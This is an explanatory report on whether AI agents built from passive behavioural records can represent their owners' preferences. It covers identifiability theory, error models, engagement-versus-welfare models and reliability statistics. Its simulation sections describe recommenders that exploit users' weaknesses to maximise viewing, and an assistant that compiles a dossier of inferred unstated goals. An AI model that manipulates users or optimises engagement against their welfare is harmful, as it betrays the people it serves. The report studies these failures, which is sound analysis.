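# Can AI agents built from behavioural records represent a person's preferences?

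## What a preference agent is and what it is supposed to match

A preference agent is an AI system that answers or acts in place of one particular person, in the way that person would want. Researchers and companies have proposed such agents for shopping, bargaining, answering surveys and voting. Much of an agent's information about its owner can come from passive behavioural records, the data people leave while doing something else, such as clicks, purchases, viewing times, locations and messages. Whether an agent built from these records represents its owner correctly depends a good deal on what counts as correct. For example, an agent's owner might rent a flat on a road that delivery vans use as a short cut. The road could close to through traffic if the residents paid for it, and the agent has to state the most its owner would pay each month for a quiet street.

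The case adapts one in *Coasean Bargaining at Scale*, an essay by Seb Krier, who heads a policy team at Google DeepMind but wrote it in a personal capacity. The economist Ronald Coase argued that if bargaining were cheap and easy, a polluter and a neighbour could strike a private deal without the need for regulation. In practice, somebody has to find everyone affected, learn what each of them wants, agree terms and enforce them. This is usually more trouble than the deal is worth, so towns use blunt rules instead. In the part of London where Krier once lived, residents shut their streets to cars at certain hours, which annoyed taxi drivers and shopkeepers. Krier proposes giving everyone a personal agent. A household's agent would post a price for driving down the street, a taxi's agent would pay it or choose another route, and a woman in labour would go through free. The agents would turn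 preferences that people now have no occasion to state, such as "what premium you'd pay for a car-free street", into prices that other machines could read.

All of this depends on the agent having the right figure. Krier describes a bargaining club in which each homeowner privately enters the least they would accept from a developer, under rules that make it in their interest to be honest. Those rules discourage lying, but they don't correct a figure that a person or agent reports honestly but gets wrong. Krier grants that an agent's model of its owner would never be perfect, and says the hardest part of the scheme is designing an agent that is aligned with its user and showing that it is.

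Simpler agents are already on sale. OpenAI now offers its Dots assistant to subscribers who pay $20 a month. A dot can browse the web, send email and make purchases through whatever accounts its user connects, Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse*. It starts with context from ChatGPT's memory and then learns how the user likes to work, according to OpenAI's *Getting started with your dot*. OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* lists watching for apartments that fit a user's budget and preferences among the everyday uses, and an agent doing that job already has to trade quiet against rent. Meta's competing assistant, Muse, updates a file on its user every hour, drawing on chats, messages and emails it has read, and infers goals that users "have not said out loud", according to an analysis of its internal instructions in TIME's *Meta’s Muse AI Agent Is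 Building a Dossier On You* (2026). Meta did not dispute the findings. The instructions show what Muse collects, but not whether the inferred goals are really the user's.

### Records and answers

A passive record is something a person produces without being asked for it, unlike an answer given on request. The owner's rent payments, searches on a property site and purchases of earplugs are passive records. So is an email to a friend grumbling about the vans, even though it contains an opinion. Survey replies, interviews and the setting of a slider marked "how much do you mind noise?" are answers on request. Krier's imagined agent would draw on both kinds of data, because it would learn continuously as well as from many conversations and "knobs and sliders".

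Economists distinguish between a stated preference, which is what a person says they want or would choose, and a revealed preference, which is what their actual choices are taken to show. That inference can be wrong because a record of a choice seldom includes the choice set, meaning the options that were available and that the person noticed at the time. For example, a lease shows that a person rented a flat on a noisy road, but not whether a quiet one was available that week.

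Records are still attractive because they take no effort from the owner. In *The Coasean Singularity?*, a chapter on what AI agents may do to markets, Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues give two reasons why an agent might miss what its owner wants. The owner may be unable to state it fully or consistently (nobody will compare every pair of titles in the Netflix catalogue, for example), or the agent may misread what the owner did state. They add that the difficulty grows with the number of things a person cares about. Someone selling a house mostly trades price against speed, while a buyer weighs commute, schools, safety, layout and dozens of other features, and small errors in reporting can spread. The amount a buyer would pay for a quiet street is a single number, but it depends on how they weigh all the other features.

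Older recommendation systems could not do this because, as Shahidi and colleagues point out, they take fixed kinds of input and serve one setting. Netflix's television recommender, in their example, cannot recommend financial products, even if viewing habits contain some hint about which ones a person would prefer. An agent that works in ordinary language can use the lease, the earplugs and the email together.

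### How developers build one

Most current designs start from a general language model, a program trained on large amounts of text to predict what comes next. They differ in how they use the person's data.

The most direct way is to put the owner's whole log into the prompt (the text the model receives with each request), followed by the question about the street. *LUNAR* (Zhang, Tong and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models this way on everyday requests from 150 simulated users, each with roughly 950 records covering twelve weeks of activity in clothing, food, housing and travel. A judging model scored the personalisation of the replies from 1 to 5. The best average was 3.90 with the full log and 4.07 with only the records relevant to the request, so the irrelevant records make the replies somewhat less personalised.

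Retrieval automates that selection. A search program picks out the stored records that look most relevant and places only those in the prompt. The model doesn't change, so the developer doesn't have to retrain it for every user, as *Less Is Personal* (2026) notes. But search programs mostly select records that are similar in meaning to the question. A question about a quiet street will bring up the complaint email and miss the payslips showing that the owner works nights, which may be better evidence. *VIBE-Bench* (Jiang, Deng and colleagues, 2026) tests personalisation methods on this kind of gap between similarity and relevance. In one task, the way a person talks about a topic such as sport gives a clue to their personality, which in turn affects what kind of advice will help them through an upsetting event. The methods tested relied largely on surface resemblance and did not reliably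 learn this link.

Developers can also have a model compress the history into a short profile, such as "light sleeper, careful with money", which then goes into the prompt. *When Personalization Misleads* (2026) treats this as one of the two main families of method, alongside retrieval. A profile loses detail. Zhang and colleagues compared retrieval of the raw records with a memory system that first condenses the log into brief statements of fact, and retrieval did better with all 19 models, by 0.21 points on average. The loss could be serious for the quiet street, because a profile reading "dislikes noise" doesn't record how much the person dislikes it.

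Fine-tuning changes the model itself. The developer continues its training on the person's own messages, emails or other text, which shifts its internal parameters towards that person's tone, style and preferences. The developer can also add retrieval to supply facts. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) lists the drawbacks of training on individual users: it needs a lot of data, which is often scarce; it can overfit to a user's patterns; and it takes far more computation than prompting or retrieval.

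A high score on LUNAR would not show that an agent has the owner's price right. Zhang and colleagues generated their logs artificially, using anonymised real ones as a guide, so there is no actual owner to ask. The judge worked from a list of points that a language model had drawn up from the records.

### Four things an agent could match

Suppose the owner says in a survey that a quiet street would be worth £60 a month (the figures here are invented). When the scheme opens and the owner would actually have to pay, they will sign up for no more than £25. After a month's free trial, the owner is sleeping better, has thought about what else the money would buy, and settles on £40. According to the log, the owner also opens a property site every night at ten and looks through the listings, cheapest first.

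An agent that predicts the next action could be right almost every night, which would be useful to the property site. But the prediction doesn't show how much the owner would pay for quiet, and the owner may start with the cheap listings only because the site puts them at the top. More nights of the same log may not help, since theorists have proved that behaviour alone is compatible with many different preferences.

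An agent that answers £60 matches the owner's survey answer, which would satisfy a pollster. But if it could sign contracts, it would commit the owner to paying as much as £35 a month more than they would actually agree to. An agent that answers £25 matches the owner's real choice but not the survey answer, and it would turn down a £35 scheme that the owner, after the trial, would have been glad to have.

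That last figure, £40, is the owner's considered preference, meaning what a person would endorse after information and reflection. It is the most appealing target and the hardest to check. Rothschild, in *Economists can help ensure the AI disruption brings society to the good place*, a response to the chapter by Shahidi and colleagues, argues that when an agent fails to infer what someone wants, the cause is often the person's own "imprecise, latent, or evolving" grasp of it. In such cases, he argues, the agent may be more useful in helping them work it out. This is reasonable, since someone who has never lived on a quiet street has little basis for judging what it is worth to them. But the argument can also excuse an agent's mistakes, because any disagreement with the owner could be presented as better insight into what the owner would want on reflection. Checking this requires giving the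 owner the information or a trial and then asking them again.

Rothschild also distinguishes an agent that assists from one that transacts. Misjudging a preference matters more when the agent transacts. An agent that presents five quiet flats gives its owner a chance to notice that the rents are too high, whereas an agent that signs a lease commits its owner before they can check.

Even the real choice may depend on who holds the right to begin with. Krier notes that people demand far more to give up a right than they would pay to acquire it. The owner who would pay £25 to be rid of the vans might want £70 to let them back in, so the agent needs the figure that matches the owner's starting position. Krier leaves open whether agents should correct for such quirks or represent them faithfully. In effect, this means deciding whether the agent should match the considered preference or the real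 choice.

### Why a recorded answer can mislead

Developers train agents on recorded choices and answers, and testers check them against more of the same. Both sets of data contain distortions.

Measurement error is the part of a recorded choice or answer that does not come from the preference under study, as when the owner misreads the question or types 60 instead of 50. An agent that learns from the error may repeat it, and a test that treats the error as the correct answer will mark an accurate agent wrong.

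A context effect is a change in a person's choice between the same options, caused by the other options available or by how the options are ordered or described. The owner might accept a £30 scheme when the leaflet also lists one at £90, but refuse the same scheme when the leaflet lists it alone.

Hypothetical bias is the difference between what people say they would choose or pay and what they do when the choice is real. For the owner it is £35, the gap between the £60 in the survey and the £25 on the bill.

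Testers usually evaluate an agent on held-out questions, which are questions or choices they have kept back from it. Because people do not always give the same answer twice, testers may also ask the person the same questions on two occasions and measure how often the answers match, which is called test-retest consistency. The agent's normalised accuracy is the rate at which it matches the person's answers, divided by the person's test-retest consistency. A Stanford team used this measure for agents built from interviews. If the person repeats 80 answers out of 100 and the agent matches 60, the normalised accuracy is 60/80, or 0.75.

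### The dispute over the word "twin"

A language model that has data about one real person and responds as that person is often called a "digital twin". The term comes from engineering, where it means a computer model of, for instance, a turbine. Sensors keep the model in step with the real machine, and engineers can measure how well it fits. Annoni, Battisti and Marchegiani (2026), in *Personalised LLMs and the risks of the digital twin metaphor*, argue that the term is too strong when the original is a human being. They consider three possible meanings. The first is that the system's output closely resembles the person's. The second is that the system also has access to the facts, memories and experiences that make up the person's identity, and acts consistently across work, friendship and family. The third is that it also has experiences like the person's own. In their view, current systems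 meet none of these standards, and the term encourages misplaced trust among patients, grieving relatives and others whom such trust could harm.

For the first and weakest reading, Annoni and colleagues' main evidence is an experiment with the philosopher Daniel Dennett. Researchers fine-tuned a model on Dennett's writings, put ten philosophical questions to both him and the model, and asked people to tell Dennett's answer from four by the model. Experts on Dennett's work and readers of a philosophy blog were largely able to do so. The study appeared in 2024 and used a model now several generations old, so it is weak evidence about what present-day systems can do. Annoni and colleagues also argue that people change, while a trained model is a snapshot. This argument doesn't depend on the study's date, but it applies more to fine-tuning than to a file like Muse's, which changes by the hour.

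Annoni and colleagues report that Voinea and co-authors make the opposite complaint, that "twin" is too weak. Voinea and co-authors prefer "AI Simulated Mind", because a twin is a separate individual who is only similar, while these systems simulate the person themselves. Annoni and colleagues think this name makes the overstatement worse, and are more sympathetic to describing the systems as playing a role. Marketing tends towards the stronger claim. For example, a heading in OpenAI's *Introducing dots* calls the product "an extension of you".

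Resemblance may be the wrong thing to argue about for an agent that has to name a price. The agent could write emails that the owner's friends would never question and still bid £60 when the owner would bid £25, or it could bid £25 in prose that nobody would mistake for the owner's. Annoni and colleagues say that a twin need not give the exact response the person would have given, because human responses vary with mood and circumstance and in most cases nobody could verify the match. For a preference agent, however, matching the person's response is the requirement that counts. When the response is a price, a vote or a choice between two flats, testers can check the match with held-out questions and use test-retest consistency to allow for the owner's own changes of answer.

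## Theory: what behaviour alone can establish

An agent can do well on held-out questions and still be wrong about what its owner wants, because very different preferences can lead to the same choices. This is a problem of identification, meaning whether unlimited data of a given kind would single out one answer. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2018) proved that even a complete record of behaviour does not single out one set of preferences. Their paper is about inverse reinforcement learning, in which a program watches someone act and tries to infer the goal behind the actions.

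### One habit, three explanations

Armstrong and Mindermann describe a person as having two hidden parts. The reward function, R, gives a number to every action in every situation, with higher numbers for what the person wants more. The planner, p, turns those wants into actions and contains all of the person's skill, haste, forgetfulness and bias. Together they produce the policy, p(R) = π, which is what the person does in every situation.

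The observer is assumed to know the whole of π already. No real log comes close, since π covers situations the person has never met. Such an observer can predict every action, so watching for longer would add nothing. The only task left is to work out which p and R produced the behaviour.

Suppose a customer orders a burger rather than a salad every lunchtime. They might value a burger at 1 and a salad at 0, and always pick the option with the higher value. They might value a burger at −1 and a salad at 0, and always pick the lower. Or they might have no preference and order burgers out of habit. All three explanations predict a burger every day, and Armstrong and Mindermann show how to construct the same three kinds of explanation for any policy. Every possible reward function fits the observed actions, because it can be paired with a planner that ignores the reward and produces those actions.

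This ambiguity doesn't matter for a program that only predicts what a person will have for lunch, but it matters a great deal for one that orders the lunch, because the same log could justify a burger, a salad or nothing in particular. Armstrong and Mindermann use a theorem from Everitt and colleagues to show how large the loss could be. Whatever the agent does, there is some reward function that behaviour alone cannot rule out under which its loss is at least half of the worst possible.

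Researchers already knew of milder ambiguities. Behaviour can't reveal whether all the rewards have been doubled, but this is harmless because the person would make the same choices either way. An observer may also have seen the person in too few situations, and can fix that by watching them in more. Watching more situations can't separate what the person wants from the errors they make, because π already specifies what they would do in every situation.

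### Why the simplest explanation is not enough

When several theories fit the data, scientists usually prefer the simplest. The theory that a customer minimises their own satisfaction sounds needlessly complicated. Armstrong and Mindermann tested this intuition with a formal measure of simplicity, Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a description of a thing.

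Their argument starts from the fact that running the planner on the reward function produces the policy. Any such pair therefore contains the policy and can't be much simpler than it. The pair "no preferences, fixed habits" is barely longer than the policy, because it only adds an instruction to ignore rewards. The pair "wants to do exactly what it does, and does it" is nearly as short. These empty explanations are therefore at or near the minimum length.

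The perverse explanation, in which a person wants the opposite of everything they actually want, is almost exactly as simple as a full and accurate account of their wants and biases. Turning any pair (p, R) into its opposite (−p, −R) takes only a short instruction to reverse both signs.

Armstrong and Mindermann also argue that the accurate account is longer than the empty ones. It would have to include, for example, how far an irrelevant number shifts what this person will pay for chocolate, and why the shift is smaller for wine. People from different cultures, and even the same person on different days, disagree about which choices are irrational, so the account would also have to include many judgements that the policy doesn't determine. They offer this greater length as a conjecture, and it is the weakest step in their argument. Human behaviour is complicated, and the shortest program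 that reproduces it might be the accurate account of the mind behind it. But they proved that even then, the account with both signs reversed would be about as short. The proof assumes a reasonable programming language, because one could invent a language in which the right answer is a single character.

The weak assumption that people mostly try to get what they want is enough to rule out the perverse explanation, but it comes from outside the data. Armstrong and Mindermann call such additions normative assumptions, because they specify what counts as a want and what counts as a mistake. They think people must share assumptions of this kind, because otherwise people could not agree so often about what others want.

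### A burger seven times in ten

Real customers are less regular. Suppose this one orders the burger on 70% of days and the salad on the rest. Economists commonly analyse such choices with a logit model, in which people usually pick the option they value more but sometimes do not, and slip less often when the difference is large. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, use the same rule. Let d be how much more the customer values the burger, and let α be the precision of their choices, where zero means choosing at random and infinity means never slipping. Then

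probability of burger = 1 / (1 + e^(−αd)), so ln(probability of burger / probability of salad) = αd.

Here the odds are 0.7/0.3, or 2.33, and their logarithm is 0.85. The record of lunches therefore determines only the product αd, which is 0.85. The customer could like burgers much more and choose carelessly (d = 8.5, α = 0.1), or like them slightly more and choose with great care (d = 0.085, α = 10). A hundred lunches would let us estimate the product to within about 0.4, and 10,000 to within about 0.04, but neither would let us separate α from d.

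A change in price would help. If the burger goes up by $1 and the customer now orders it half the time, the extra dollar has exactly cancelled the preference, so the burger was worth $1 more to them than the salad. Their precision is 0.85 per dollar. A bargaining agent needs this kind of figure, which repeated choices at the old price could not provide. The figure holds only if the customer noticed the new price and chooses as carefully as before.

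It also holds only if the logit model describes the customer's errors correctly, and two other explanations fit the 70% equally well. The customer may want the salad but, on seven days in ten, smell the grill and order a burger on impulse. Or they may want the salad but wrongly believe on those days that the salad bar has closed. An agent acting for the customer should order a burger if the customer really prefers burgers, and probably a salad if the cause is impulse. If the cause is the false belief, it should just tell the customer that the salad bar is open.

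Beck (2024), in *The Specter of Revealed Preference Theory*, gives a sharper case of false belief. Sam eats a spoonful of wasabi, mistaking it for avocado. Anyone who concludes that Sam likes wasabi by the spoonful will probably predict Sam's next meal badly. Beck uses the case to argue against a view still popular among economists, that a preference is simply a pattern in someone's choices. On that view, economists can work from choice data, which is mostly what they have, without having to infer a hidden want. But the pattern depends on what the person believed, so it may not hold when they believe something else, a situation a preference agent will often face.

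Changing what the customer knows or when they order could help distinguish the three explanations for the burger order. If the customer switches to salad after hearing that the salad bar is open, a false belief was the cause. If they switch when they order lunch at breakfast time, impulse becomes the more likely explanation. Even then, someone has to decide whether the breakfast preference should count for more than the lunchtime one, and they can't determine that by observing more lunches.

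### What the assumptions have to supply

Armstrong and Mindermann thought their result was "no reason for despair", and earlier and later studies show how much we can infer about a person's preferences from their behaviour if we make a few assumptions. These assumptions must cover whether the person acts for or against their preferences, what kinds of error they make, and how consistent those errors are across situations.

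Evans and colleagues assume that their simulated diners may err in a particular way, through hyperbolic discounting, which is a strong pull towards whatever is available immediately. It leads people to take $100 today over $110 tomorrow, while preferring $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30. One diner goes to a doughnut shop on two trips out of three and to a vegetarian café on the other. A standard model treats the café trip as noise and implies that the diner prefers doughnuts. The model that allows for temptation gives a probability of 0.59 that the diner prefers the café. That is only slightly above even odds, and it depends on how likely the researchers initially assumed random choice to be, but it reverses the conclusion that counting visits would give.

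People reason in a similar way. Evans and colleagues showed 120 volunteers the routes of such diners, and the volunteers rated highest the explanations in which the diner gave in to temptation or took a detour to avoid it. But the volunteers had already seen trips that suggested the diner liked the café, so they did not have to work out the preference from scratch.

Specifying the type of error by hand is risky because the guess may be wrong. *Human irrationality* (2021) used simulations to compare programs given the type of error a person made with programs that always assumed random slips. It found that assuming the wrong type of error harmed the inference far more than the errors themselves did. For instance, a short-sighted person may walk to a small nearby reward because they never noticed a large one further off. A program that assumes they saw both will infer that they don't much want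 the large one.

In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) tested whether a program could instead learn the errors from data, using simulated people moving around small grids. Some were short-sighted, some overconfident, some prone to temptation and some fully rational. The researchers had set the rewards, so they could check what the program inferred. They assumed that each simulated person planned in the same way across similar grids, and that this way was close to rational. They built in the second assumption by first training the program's planner on perfectly rational behaviour.

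When the researchers acted on the rewards inferred by the program with the rational starting point, they obtained on average 86% of the maximum possible. Without that starting point, they obtained about 3%. Yet on new grids, the version without it predicted 72% of a fully rational person's moves, against 64% for the version with it. A test that used only held-out choices would therefore have favoured the program that had learned almost nothing useful about what the person wanted, which is the failure Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem allows.

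Shah and colleagues also tried supplying some of the true rewards in advance, and obtained 90%. To do the same, a preference agent would need some situations in which the owner's wants are already certain, so that it could learn from them how the owner errs. Shah and colleagues warn that people probably err differently in different kinds of task, so what the agent learns from the owner's grocery shopping may not apply to choosing a flat.

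No model of human error will be perfect, so it matters how easily small mistakes in the model cause large mistakes about preferences. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) proves one discouraging result and one encouraging one. The discouraging one is that, when actions vary continuously, an arbitrarily small mistake in the model can produce an enormous mistake in the inferred reward. However, the proof relies on a hypothetical person who behaves oddly only at the exact actions in the data set.

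Hong and colleagues prove a limit on the error in the inferred reward when a person's behaviour meets certain conditions. The key condition, strong log-concavity, roughly means that making an option more rewarding never turns a person against it. For example, someone who prefers chocolate to vanilla won't switch to vanilla because the chocolate improves. Under this condition, the expected squared error in the inferred reward is at most 2/c times the average gap between the assumed behaviour and the real behaviour, where c measures how strongly the condition holds. A more accurate model of the person therefore lowers the limit on the error. Hong and colleagues found the same pattern in recordings of ten people playing Lunar Lander, a game of steering a spacecraft onto a pad. The players misjudged gravity and often crashed short of the pad. The program's estimate of the pad's position improved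 as the assumed model came closer to how they really played.

This is good evidence that inference can tolerate moderate errors, but it doesn't answer Armstrong and Mindermann, because Hong and colleagues assume that only one reward function fits once the true model of behaviour is known. Several may fit. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that the first formal paper on the subject, published in 2000, already described this ambiguity for perfectly rational people. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (2024) extends the analysis to people who discount hyperbolically and identifies exactly which reward functions remain possible.

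Assumptions about the preferences themselves can also fill gaps in a log. In *Revealed Invariant Preference*, Caradonna and Chambers (2024) study rules such as stationarity, which says that adding the same item to the start of two plans should not change which plan a person prefers. Suppose a person chooses among long-term fruit deliveries and has never chosen directly between plans X and Y. They choose "apple, then X" over "banana, then Y", and "banana, then X" over "apple, then Y". Under stationarity, these two choices imply that they prefer X to Y, because the opposite ranking would make their preferences circular.

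Data can also show that the same rule is wrong for a particular person. If the person makes the reverse pair of choices when the first fruit is a cherry or a dragon fruit, the rule implies that they also prefer Y to X, so no stationary preference fits. But no data can refute the assumption that people aim at what they want, because the perverse explanation fits every log equally well.

### How engagement can rise while welfare falls

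*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) builds a model around impulse, which was one of several possible explanations in the burger example. It starts with a party guest who absent-mindedly finishes a bowl of crisps. A considerate host might refill the bowl when the guest was hoping that somebody would take it away. If the bowl had held salad, refilling it would probably have been right.

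In the model, a person scrolls through a stream of posts or videos. Their reflective side gets an average value v from each item while it remains interested, and gives up W, the value of whatever else the person could be doing. After each item, the reflective side stays interested with probability q. The impulsive side wants the next item with probability p, and whenever it does, the person keeps scrolling even if the reflective side would rather stop. Kleinberg and colleagues call p the "moreishness" of the content.

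A session then has two phases. The reflective side stays interested for 1/(1−q) items on average and gains v − W from each. After that, impulse keeps the person scrolling for another p/(1−p) items on average, and each of those costs W. So

average session length = 1/(1−q) + p/(1−p)

average welfare = (v−W)/(1−q) − pW/(1−p).

If the second figure would be negative, the reflective side does not open the app. The table shows how the results change as the platform makes its content more moreish, using q = 0.9, v = 1.5 and W = 1, values chosen for this report to give round numbers.

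| Moreishness (p) | Items per session | Welfare per session |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 11 | 4 |
| 0.8 | 14 | 1 |
| 0.83 | 15 | 0 |
| Higher | 0 (the person quits) | 0 |

A platform that treats longer sessions as a sign that users are happier would see steady progress down to the fourth row, and then lose the user without warning. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when only moreishness varies, the content that maximises engagement always leaves the user with zero welfare. The platform in their model is trying to make users happy, but it fails because it assumes that what they do is what they want.

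Longer sessions can also accompany higher welfare. If the content had instead become more interesting, with p at zero and q rising to 0.933, sessions would average the same 15 items, but welfare would have risen to 7.5.

A longer log would not necessarily help distinguish good sessions from bad ones either. Suppose v = 3 and W = 1. One app has q = 0.9 and p = 0.8, so its users want about ten items, see four more than they wanted and gain 16 in welfare. Another has q = 0.8 and p = 0.9, so its users want five items, see nine more and gain only 1. Sessions average 14 items on both apps. Because the two phases follow the same kind of random process, swapping p and q does not change the distribution of session lengths, so the apps would be indistinguishable even with an unlimited record of session lengths.

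Kleinberg and colleagues suggest that surveying a small number of users about how long they had meant to stay could tell the two apps apart, since the answers would be ten items for one and five for the other. Other behaviour may help too, because in the model the reflective side decides whether to open the app. But the model treats the reflective side's preferences as the person's real ones. This is a normative assumption of the kind Armstrong and Mindermann describe, and someone who thinks an evening of idle scrolling is worth having could reasonably reject it.

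More data about a person can lead an agent with the wrong goal to serve that person worse. In *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities*, Gorman and Armstrong (2022) simulate a video recommender that aims only to have people watch to the end. Videos differ in features that people enjoy, such as the story, and in tricks that hold them, such as cliffhangers. A recommender that knew everything about its users got them to finish 77% of its choices, but left them worse off than if they had done something else, with an average score of −2.4. One that picked what they would most enjoy got them to finish 46% and scored about +3. The sizes of these scores mean little because the researchers chose the scoring formula. A third recommender, which also aimed only to have videos finished, began by knowing just its users' preferences and served them less well as it learned their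 weaknesses from what they watched.

### What more records do to the error

Suppose an agent has the right goal and estimates a single number, such as the most its owner would pay to have shopping delivered. Each past order gives one estimate. The estimates have a standard deviation of $8, partly because of mood and misread prices. They are also $3 too high on average, because the owner tends to order when tired.

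If the agent averages n figures, its error has two parts: the $3 bias, and the average of n random errors. Squaring the total and taking its expected value gives the bias squared plus the variance divided by n. The cross term vanishes because the random errors average zero. Taking the square root gives the typical size of the error:

root-mean-square error = √(variance/n + bias²).

| Orders (n) | Variance/n | Bias² | Typical error |
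|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 16 | 9 | $5.00 |
| 64 | 1 | 9 | $3.16 |
| 6,400 | 0.01 | 9 | $3.00 |

The first sixty extra orders reduce the error by $1.84, but the next 6,336 reduce it by only 16 cents, and no number of further orders would bring it below $3. Eight answers with the same scatter but no bias would give a smaller error, $2.83. Judged by scatter alone, the agent's estimate after 6,400 orders would seem accurate to within about 10 cents, which makes the agent look far more reliable than it is.

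The formula assumes that the owner's true figure doesn't change, that the random errors are independent, and that every record has the same average bias. If errors cluster, as they would if the owner had a bad month, extra records help even less than the table suggests. But a new kind of record may have a different bias. Orders made on rested mornings could reveal the effect of tiredness, and the agent could then correct for it, provided someone has decided that the rested figure is the right one. The formula shows that an agent cannot remove a bias shared by all its records by averaging them, but only experiments can show whether real agents stop improving.

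### When the log leaves choices out

Bias can arise even if every record is accurate, because a log seldom covers all of a person's choices. A shopping app has the late-night orders and misses the market stall. Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, worked out how much this costs. For any data set, the gap between the average of the recorded cases and the average of all cases is the product of three terms:

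error = ρ × √((1−f)/f) × σ.

Here σ is the standard deviation across all cases, f is the fraction of cases in the log, and ρ is the correlation between a case's value and whether it was logged. If logging is unrelated to value, ρ will be close to zero.

A simple random sample of size m has an expected squared error of about σ²/m. Setting this equal to the square of Meng's expression, and solving for m, gives the effective sample size, the number of randomly chosen cases that would be equally accurate:

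n_eff = f / ((1−f)ρ²).

Suppose a person makes a million choices and a log captures 10,000 of them, so f is 1%. Suppose also that ρ is 0.05, a correlation most researchers would dismiss as negligible. Then n_eff = 0.01 / (0.99 × 0.0025), which is about 4, so the 10,000 recorded choices estimate the person's average about as accurately as four choices drawn at random. With the $8 standard deviation from the delivery example, the log's average would be off by about $4.

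For a given ρ, the value of a log depends on the fraction of choices it captures, not the raw count. A log of a million choices out of a hundred million would also be worth four, while a log of half of all choices would be worth 400.

Meng's example was the 2016 American presidential election. People's reports of whether they would vote for Donald Trump had an estimated ρ of only −0.005. At that level, answers from 1% of eligible voters, about 2.3 million people, would be as accurate as a random sample of about 400. Meng warns that "the more the data, the surer we fool ourselves", because ordinary margins of error shrink as the number of answers grows.

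If we apply this to one person, their choices replace the voters in Meng's example as the population. The calculation assumes that the agent is estimating a plain average over a fixed set of choices, that each record is accurate, and that nobody has reweighted the data to correct for missing choices. Information about why some choices are missing can improve the estimate. If the app loses only market purchases, for example, a few market receipts would make the estimate much more accurate. But the agent cannot calculate ρ from the log, because ρ depends on the choices that the log leaves out. To estimate it, someone has to collect a sample of those choices or ask the owner about them.

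## Repeated measurement: how consistent people are with themselves

An agent that averages many records removes only the random part of their error, so its developer needs to know how large that part is. Researchers measure it by putting the same question or choice to the same people twice. When the measure gives a score, such as a rating of one's willingness to take risks, they usually report the correlation between the two occasions. It is 1 if everyone keeps the same position relative to everyone else, and about 0 if the first score gives no clue to the second. If only random error separates the two occasions, this correlation equals the measure's reliability:

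reliability = variance between people / (variance between people + error variance).

A low reliability can mean that people are erratic or just that they are alike. Suppose the errors have a variance of 1. If people's true scores have a variance of 4, the reliability is 0.8. If the true scores have a variance of 1, the reliability is 0.5, although each person's answers are as steady as before. A shift that everybody shares also leaves the correlation between repeated measurements unchanged. If a recession makes every respondent two points more cautious, the correlation stays the same even though nobody has repeated their answer.

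### Questionnaires and behavioural tasks

In *Risk preference shares the psychometric structure of major psychological traits*, Frey, Pedroni and colleagues (2017) gave 39 measures of risk-taking to 1,507 adults aged 20 to 36 in Basel and Berlin. Some were questionnaires about attitudes to risk, and some asked how often people did risky things such as smoking or gambling. The others came from behavioural tasks, mostly played for money, such as choosing between lotteries or pumping up a simulated balloon that might burst. Six months later, 109 participants repeated all the measures.

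*A systematic review and meta-analyses of the temporal stability and convergent validity* (Bagaïni, Liu and colleagues, 2025) pooled 358 measures of risk preference from 33 long-running panels with 579,114 respondents. The brackets in the table give the range in which each average probably lies.

| Kind of measure | Frey and colleagues: correlation after six months | Bagaïni and colleagues: estimated reliability |
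|---|---|---|
| Attitude questionnaires | 0.68 (0.64 to 0.72) | 0.61 (0.52 to 0.70) |
| Reported frequency of risky behaviour | 0.65 (0.52 to 0.77) | 0.60 (0.42 to 0.78) |
| Behavioural tasks | 0.46 (0.29 to 0.63) | 0.25 (0.17 to 0.34) |

Any real change in people over the six months lowers the Basel and Berlin figures, whereas only random error lowers the pooled estimates. The pooled estimates are nevertheless lower, especially for tasks, when they should be higher. Most of the panels' questionnaires consisted of a single question, which may explain part of the difference in the first row but not the difference for tasks, which usually had several trials. The estimates also varied a good deal between panels, so 0.25 is not a fixed property of behavioural tasks.

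*An investigation of the convergent validity and test–retest reliability*, a study of three measures of uncertainty preference, gives 0.8 as the benchmark psychologists often use for reliability, usually over a gap of one or two weeks. All six averages fall short of it, but some individual measures reach it. In the pooled data, reports of smoking had a reliability of 0.91, while reports of ethically risky behaviour had only 0.18. Frey and colleagues also extracted a general factor, a single score for what the measures have in common, which had a retest correlation of 0.85. This score drew on the questionnaires and reported behaviour, but almost not at all on the tasks.

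Results are similar for self-regulation, a family of traits that includes impulsivity, self-control and delay discounting (how much less people value a reward when it comes later). In *A large-scale analysis of test-retest reliabilities of self-regulation measures*, Enkavi, Eisenberg and colleagues (2017) had 150 people complete 37 tasks and 23 questionnaires twice, on average 115 days apart. The tasks were again less reliable than the questionnaires.

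The team's article, *Large-scale analysis of test-retest reliabilities of self-regulation measures* (2019), attributes the gap to differences in how much people vary from one another. Experimenters tend to favour tasks in which nearly everyone reacts the same way, because their effects are easy to reproduce. But these tasks are poor at telling one person from another, which a preference agent needs to do.

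The questionnaires probably capture something real, so their greater steadiness is unlikely to come only from people having a fixed and mistaken picture of themselves. Frey and colleagues point to earlier research on impulsivity, in which people's descriptions of themselves correlated at about 0.5 with descriptions by others who knew them. Behavioural tasks correlated with those outside descriptions at only about 0.1. However, we can't infer from this how reliable a passive log is, because the "frequency" measures were people's own reports of what they did.

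A sample average may also be wrong for a particular owner. Falk, Henkel and colleagues (2025) argue that survey answers are imprecise because people have limited self-knowledge, and that some know themselves better than others. They developed a way to estimate each respondent's precision from the pattern of their answers, and found that using it made survey questions better at explaining other outcomes. An agent could use a similar method to decide how much weight to give its owner's answers.

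### How noise hides agreement

Noise makes two measures look less related than they are, an effect that statisticians call attenuation. If the errors in the two measures are independent, then

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of one × reliability of the other).

The pooled reliability is 0.61 for attitude questionnaires and 0.25 for tasks. Even if both measured exactly the same willingness to take risks, their scores would correlate at only 0.39, the square root of the product of the two reliabilities.

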